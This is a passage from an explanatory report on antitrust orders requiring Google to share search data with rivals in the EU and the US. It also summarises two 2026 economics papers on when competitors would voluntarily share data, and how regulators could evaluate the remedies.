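Google argues that the data-sharing order should be suspended because it would cause irreversible harm, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). If a court later rules for Google, it can order recipients to delete the data, but it can't undo what they learned from it. A suspension, however, would give Google more years without the competition that the order is meant to create.

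### The remedy in United States v. Google

In August 2024, as MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* recounts, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements next to search results. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results.

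Mehta's order covers some user behavior data and some data from Google's index of web pages, but no advertising data. The European decision doesn't include the index, though recipients will be able to see which pages Google's users were shown. The American remedy therefore more directly helps a rival that can't afford to crawl the whole web. It also sets the price at marginal cost and covers AI companies. According to Fortune (2025), the remedies last six years and a technical committee helps enforce them. The committee will also establish the privacy protections, whereas the Commission wrote its protections into its decision.

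The court entered its final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to a brief by Public Knowledge (2026), an advocacy group that supports the remedies. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data sharing, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once it had handed them over, even if it won (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused on 7 May because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say concretely what harm it would do (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026), but Google can ask again.

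In its opening brief on appeal, Google challenges both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies, PPC Land reports. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the data sharing and the inclusion of AI products. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by then. Microsoft, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo have filed briefs as non-parties, as have Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists who estimated what Google's data would add to Bing.

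The government has also appealed, because Mehta refused to ban Google from paying other companies to feature its search engine. These payments may matter more than data if Allcott and colleagues are right that sharing data would barely change market shares. But a payment ban and data sharing could also reinforce each other, since a phone maker has little reason to choose a rival whose results are noticeably worse.

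### When rivals share data voluntarily

An order to share data would be unnecessary if competitors had good reasons to share it anyway. Calzolari and colleagues' model of data pools suggested that competitors share less as competition intensifies. Two papers from November 2026 look for agreements that competitors would accept and keep.

Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, ask when an exchange is stable. In their model, each firm can give any fraction of its data to any other firm, and more accurate firms win more customers. An exchange is stable if no group of firms could all win more customers by leaving and sharing only among themselves. This definition assumes the worst case for the group, in which the remaining firms respond by sharing all their data with each other.

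If every customer chooses the most accurate firm, a stable data exchange always exists, but it may exclude some firms. Suppose three firms have equally useful data. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. If only two share with each other, they become more accurate than the third and get half each. Neither has any reason to let the third firm in, so the arrangement is stable and is also a barrier to entry.

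If less accurate firms keep some customers, there may be no stable data exchange among three firms. When two of them exchange data, the excluded firm can offer one of the pair all its data in return for a little of that firm's. The firm that accepts becomes the most accurate in the market, and the excluded firm gets at least a few customers. The original pair then breaks up, and a similar offer can break up whatever pair replaces it.

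Tang and colleagues calculate that if three firms' market shares are proportional to their accuracy, then under any exchange, the members of some group could each gain up to 50% by breaking away. With very many firms, the figure falls to about 21%. Their formula implies that the group with the most to gain from breaking away then contains about 71% of the firms.

Firms can restore stability by agreeing to split revenue equally within any group that shares data. A firm that already does well would then gain nothing from a lopsided deal. However, competitors that split their revenue have little reason to compete, so competition authorities would probably object.

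The second paper, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, proposes a contract that gives every firm the same percentage gain. A firm's profit is

profit = market share × precision

where precision is the chance that a visitor accepts the firm's offer. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's. The others receive just enough to improve their precision by the same proportion.

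Suppose the largest firm's precision would rise by 10% with all the data, from 60% to 66%. Under the contract, a smaller firm receives enough data to raise its precision from 40% to 44%, also 10%. Both firms make more sales, and neither takes customers from the other. But with all the data, the smaller firm could also have reached 66%. The incumbent would accept the contract because it keeps its lead, so the contract is a poor way to help an entrant catch up.

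The researchers tested the contract on 20,000 hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They divided the bookings among two to ten imaginary firms, which had to predict which of 100 types of hotel a customer would book. Profits rose by 8% with two firms of very different sizes and an easy task, and by up to 68% with several firms of similar size and a hard task.

A firm might hide some of its data so that its competitors receive less. The contract discourages this because a firm that reports less data also receives less. If extra data bring diminishing returns, a firm never gains by hiding data. The returns in the Expedia data did not always diminish, but a firm that was the only one hiding data could gain at most 0.04%. When two firms hid data at once, one of them could gain up to 1.4%.

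These results assume that the firms' data differ only in quantity. If some records are more useful than others, a firm could supply the promised number and keep the best ones for itself. Whatever the reasons for its design, Google's first dataset covered most searches but left out nearly all distinct queries. A contract between search engines would therefore need to specify coverage of rare queries as well as the number of records.

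Tang and colleagues do allow for different kinds of data. In a simulation with Californian house prices, they divided eight variables among three groups of four firms, so that some had incomes and others had locations. In all 30 trials where customers chose only the most accurate firm, a simple method found a stable exchange. But in the simulation, a firm that lacks one group of variables can't predict anything. In the Dutch health study, models with only some of the variables still made useful predictions. Firms that can make useful predictions without each other's data have less reason to share it than the firms in the simulation.

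### Checking whether access worked

The Commission has to evaluate its measures by July 2028. If sharing starts on time, a review in January 2028 would have a year of evidence. The review will also need figures from before the first delivery, because AI is changing how people search. In a simple comparison of 2027 with 2026, improvements that would have happened anyway could look like effects of the shared data.

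The simplest measure is how many eligible firms receive the full dataset, since Google's first offer attracted one buyer for a sample. The review should also check what the dataset contains. Google must report every quarter what share of unique queries and of query volume each privacy step removes. Reviewers should ask for these figures by language and query frequency, because a good average could hide heavy losses in languages with few speakers.

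A recipient could measure the data's effect on quality by training two versions of its ranking system, one with Google's data and one without, and assigning searches to them at random. If the data raised the click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, as Allcott and colleagues predicted for Bing, the test would need about 17,000 searches per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many searches came from the same people. Rare queries need a separate test of similar size, in which people rate the results without knowing which version produced them.

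Market share is a poor measure of success after one year, since better search results may take a long time to change people's habits. A more useful early sign is whether recipients answer more searches from their own index instead of buying results from a larger engine. Reviewers should also check whether new users stay longer than new users did before. They should repeat the privacy attack on random records and count any breaches that the audits found.

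Together, these results can show regulators what to change. If few firms apply, the likely causes are the price, the audits or the conditions for entry. If firms apply but their results for rare queries don't improve, Google may be removing too much of the data, or the firms may lack the technology to use what they get. If results improve but people don't switch even after several years, more data won't help much, and regulators should look at default settings and at what users believe about the alternatives.
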